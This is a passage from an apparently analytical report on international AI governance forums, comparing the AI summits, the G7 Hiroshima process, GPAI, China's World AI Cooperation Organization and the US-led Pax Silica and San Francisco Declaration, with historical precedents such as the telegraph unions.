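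Universal membership is therefore most useful for access and shared knowledge, which do not depend on every powerful state giving something up. A government with no testing institute can read the panel's account of the Hugging Face attack at the same time as the French government. Restraint has to start with the few countries and companies able to exercise it. One participant in the July discussion compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions rather than creating new frameworks. That role seems realistic, although the UN's work on AI depends on voluntary donations and only one more session of the dialogue is scheduled.

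## Forums of chosen members: summits, the G7 and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments that find the UN too slow can form smaller groups with partners they choose. Such a group can leave out the states most likely to object, agree on a text within months and ask more of its members than all 193 UN members would accept. But it has no say over the computing power of the countries it leaves out. China has about a seventh of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and the United States has three-quarters.

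Even UN agencies form smaller groups. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, helped launch a commission of about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues report that it includes heads of state from countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Kazakhstan, and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This is a worthy cause, but it doesn't require frontier model developers to restrain their work.

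The five groups in the table deal with AI development more directly. Two of them rely on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 members, mostly rich democracies, and a permanent staff in Paris.

| Forum | Members | Who decides | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (since 2023) | Whoever the host invites | The host leads the drafting, and each government chooses whether to sign | No permanent staff; the host pays |
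| Hiroshima process (2023) | The G7: the US, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, with the EU | All members by consensus, with a new chair each year | No G7 secretariat; the OECD runs the company reporting |
| Global Partnership on AI (2020) | 15 founders; 44 countries at its merger with the OECD in 2024 | Member governments | OECD staff; expert centres that host governments support |
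| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 38 founding members, including China, Russia and Brazil | Not announced | Headquarters in Shanghai; budget not announced |
| Pax Silica (2025) | 24 signatories in June 2026 | The US State Department coordinates | A small American fund |

### The summits and the Seoul promise

Britain invited China to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional. The summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which scientists have kept up to date.

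Later hosts shifted the summits' focus away from safety. Britain had called its meeting a safety summit, France called the one in Paris in February 2025 an action summit, and India called the one in New Delhi a year later an impact summit. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States and China both did so, though the declaration was voluntary and committed them to little. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

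Because the series has no staff, nobody is responsible for checking whether last year's promises were kept. One promise is easy for outsiders to check. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would assess severe risks and which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the intolerable level.

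In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, found that 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks. This figure overstates the effect of the promise, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit began. Of the other 17 companies, nine published a framework and eight did not, including Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. METR's count includes Elon Musk's company xAI, which had only a draft ready for Paris and finished it that August.

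Still, nine new frameworks is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit began. They seem to have hurried to meet the deadline because the event was public.

The number of documents is a poor measure of their quality. Each company wrote its own thresholds and can change them, so a company could technically keep its promise with a framework that never stops a release. California has since made part of the promise compulsory. Its law requiring reports of grave incidents also obliges the largest developers to publish and follow a framework. The summit may have helped by giving legislators a practice that most leading American companies had already accepted.

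### The Hiroshima process

The G7 leaders began the Hiroshima process in May 2023, when Japan chaired the group. That October they issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 recommended actions such as testing models before release, reporting their limits and protecting their weights. A wider Friends Group, which started in 2024 with 49 members, supports the process but does not run it.

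Since February 2025 companies have been able to report on how they apply the code:

1. A company fills in an OECD questionnaire about how it identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and marks AI-generated content, among other things.
2. The OECD publishes the answers on a public website. Nobody inspects the company to see whether they are true.
3. The company updates its answers in later rounds.

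Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. Meta and xAI did not take part. A more recent total is hard to find. The participants accounted for much of frontier AI development, but their answers are difficult to compare. Two companies may both report that outside experts attacked their model before release, even if one hired three people for a weekend and the other hired a hundred for a month.

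Officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, using additional data sources, and have been encouraging companies to use the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. A month later, the leaders adopted nine declarations at their summit in Évian. Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the leaders' texts. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce joined the leaders for lunch. The most concrete commitments were about children, and covered chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The leaders also discussed supply chains and sharing incident reports, while their delegations discussed trusted-partner access on the sidelines.

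The omission could mean only that the process has become routine, since company reporting doesn't need a new endorsement every summer. But the leaders didn't mention the process even when they discussed incident sharing, which it already covers. The United States takes over the chair in 2027, and an American government that prefers voluntary arrangements has no obvious reason to abolish this one and little reason to strengthen it.

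### What became of the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is the oldest of the five groups, and the others could face the problems it has had. France and Canada proposed it in 2018 as an expert panel for AI, inspired by the climate panel IPCC. The United States stayed out at first because it worried that the partnership would lead to heavy regulation. It joined in 2020, and Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, presented membership as a way to counter China's approach to AI. Six years later, as White House science adviser, he told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

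GPAI started with 15 members, all of which had to support the OECD's principles on AI. Its experts worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and innovation, with support centres in Montreal and Paris. They produced reports and small practical projects, but no government had to respond to them. The partnership overlapped with the OECD from the beginning because the OECD housed its secretariat. The OECD also issued GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which the partnership's Council had revised in Tokyo that November.

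ChatGPT appeared the same month. The partnership had the experts and members to lead the response, but Japan took the question to the G7 and Britain started the summits. In July 2024 GPAI's members agreed to merge it with the OECD's own AI programme. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and had 44 countries, including six from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

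GPAI is no longer a separate institution, but something useful survived, since Brazil and Senegal now sit alongside rich countries in a body with permanent staff. When political attention moved on, GPAI had expertise but no money to distribute, no rules to make, and no access to anything its members couldn't get elsewhere, so they lost little by folding it into a larger organisation.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

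China wants a permanent organisation with a wider membership. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

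Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Twelve of the countries were Asian and ten African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and the others included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. Two weeks later, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, and by November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

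China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a telecoms body of mostly post-Soviet states, adds the functions of harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Official announcements do not specify WAICO's organs, voting rules or budget, or how many ratifications the WAICO agreement needs to take effect. A published copy of the full text is hard to find.

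These gaps matter more than the wording of the aims. If each country has one vote, China will have one of 38 votes. If votes are allocated in proportion to contributions, as Intelsat allocated them in proportion to use, China could easily have a majority, because it is the only member with several frontier developers and would probably pay much of the cost.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, published its rules in 2015. They gave the bank $100 billion in capital and China roughly a quarter of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions. Britain, Germany and France joined anyway, against American advice. Western governments have not been offered comparable terms for the World AI Cooperation Organization, though they may be more cautious about AI than about roads and power stations.

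Ratification has barely begun. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Xinhua also reported that three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to make WAICO operational. There appears to be no second ratification yet. Signing such a treaty usually expresses an intention to join, so "founding member" may still mean fairly little for the other 37.

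**China's account.** President Xi described WAICO as a response to the call of the "Global South" (developing countries) in a speech reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The foreign ministry had earlier described the proposal as a way to practise multilateralism and narrow the gap in access to AI, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. Guterres had opened the UN's own AI dialogue in Geneva eleven days before Xi's speech, so he evidently considered the two compatible.

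Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which speakers said WAICO served more for show than to produce clear commitments. They pointed out that it had no Western members and said that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

The second criticism is persuasive, because a hospital in Laos can download a Chinese model today, but nobody has announced anything it could get from WAICO. The speakers' remark that few African countries took part is less fair. Ten of the first-day signatories, over a third, were African, and three more African countries signed within weeks. That is still only 13 of Africa's 54 countries, but no other group in the table began with as many African members.

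The United States and the other G7 countries stayed out, as did most of Europe. Few have publicly explained why in detail, but Washington objects to global governance of AI in general and presents its own technology as the alternative to China's. Other governments may be waiting for the voting rules. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments were interested enough to attend but not to join.

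### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The State Department launched the American-led group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with an initial focus on supply chains. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and Chile, joined at its second summit in June 2026. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a looser text, the AI Opportunity Partnership, in favour of rapid growth in AI.

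Pax Silica has little money. The State Department expected to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total, about a seventh of the projected cost of a leading training run. The first project, which starts with a trial at Panama's ports, is a digital system that records where chips and minerals come from and helps trusted shipments clear customs faster. Participants in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan, and said that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models after the June ban.

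In the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, ten countries undertook to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that would give a hostile state a significant military or intelligence advantage, according to Park (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*. The signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the American official responsible, said that members now treated the security of the technology and its infrastructure as a shared responsibility.

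They also set up five working groups on innovation policy, the use of advanced AI in key industries, supply chain coordination, supply chain security centres, and broader security and resilience, according to *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains* (Alsaidi, 2026). The wider initiative includes joint projects and coordinated export controls. The members have agreed to help guard the technology, but public accounts of the declaration mention no promise that they will keep their access to American models, which many of them had wanted since June.

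The first ten signatories did not include the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, or Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC. Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden to sign the following week, but public confirmation that they did is hard to find. Both ASML and TSMC already work under export restrictions, so their governments' absence weakens the declaration politically more than it helps Chinese buyers get the companies' products.

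A direct reply from Beijing to the declaration is also hard to find. China had already given its general answer in July, when it presented WAICO as a partner that helps countries build their own capabilities, in contrast to an exclusive club. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen days after the declaration became public, and it does not seem to have disrupted the meeting.

### Members of both camps

Kazakhstan shows that some governments feel little obligation to choose between the United States and China. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the AI Opportunity Partnership at a summit in Washington in June 2026, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the same summit. About three weeks later, Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and the next day Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership.

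Brazil and Serbia signed the WAICO agreement and belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Brazil was also a guest at the G7's Évian summit. India hosted the 2026 AI summit, belongs to the Global Partnership and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Britain and Japan take part in every group in the table except WAICO. The United States and China take part together only in the summits, where both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts.

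Countries can easily belong to several groups while membership requires little of them. Kazakhstan can support American principles on growth and Chinese principles on fairness without breaking either. It would have to choose if membership began to carry conflicting duties. For example, if American export licences required a Kazakh data centre to keep out Chinese models, while WAICO's standards required it to run them on equal terms, the government would have to decide whether it needed American chips or Chinese software more. Kazakhstan has not signed the San Francisco Declaration, the text most likely to lead to such a choice.

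### Could rival clubs merge?

Rival groups can hinder a global forum. Each needs diplomats and technical staff, and a small country may have only two or three people who understand AI. A powerful state can also take a proposal to whichever group will approve it. Participants in the July discussion worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would make governments see AI as a contest between two blocs, and that countries might split over standards for AI agents. Software built to one bloc's standard might then not work with banks or ministries in the other.

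But rivalry also gives outsiders bargaining power, because a government that can get free models from one side and subsidised chips from the other doesn't depend on a single supplier. American and Chinese experts also already sit on the same AI committee under the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. WAICO could send its proposals there instead of writing separate standards.

Governments have merged rival technical groups before. In 1850 Austria, Prussia and two other German states formed a telegraph union with common rules and prices. France, Belgium, Spain, Switzerland and Sardinia formed another in 1855. The two unions signed agreements with each other and gradually brought their rules closer together. In 1865 France invited European governments to Paris, where 20 states created a single International Telegraph Union. Austria and Prussia went to war the following year, but the union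 survived and met in Vienna in 1868. Its successor is the ITU, the agency that launched the commission on AI in 2026.

The merger worked because a telegraph network becomes more valuable to each member when it reaches more places, regardless of how well the members' governments get along. Some work on AI also benefits from wider participation. An incident form is more useful when more countries fill it in, and test results are easier to interpret when everyone measures the same way. WAICO and the OECD could agree on a common incident form without admitting each other's members, much as the two telegraph unions began with shared rules.

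Private ownership was an obstacle in 1865 too. Britain had no seat at the Paris conference because companies ran its telegraphs, and it joined only after the government bought them out. No government is likely to buy the frontier AI companies, so a merged forum would depend on laws requiring those companies to report.

Forums that protect secrets have no such reason to merge, because a secret loses value as more people share it. The closest precedent for the San Francisco Declaration is COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. It lasted from 1950 until 1994. Russia was a founding member of the looser arrangement that replaced it in 1996, but by then the Soviet Union no longer existed. Governments that want one forum for AI would do better to start with incident forms and test methods. The 2027 summit in Geneva looks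 like the best place to propose this, because both the United States and China have kept attending the summits.
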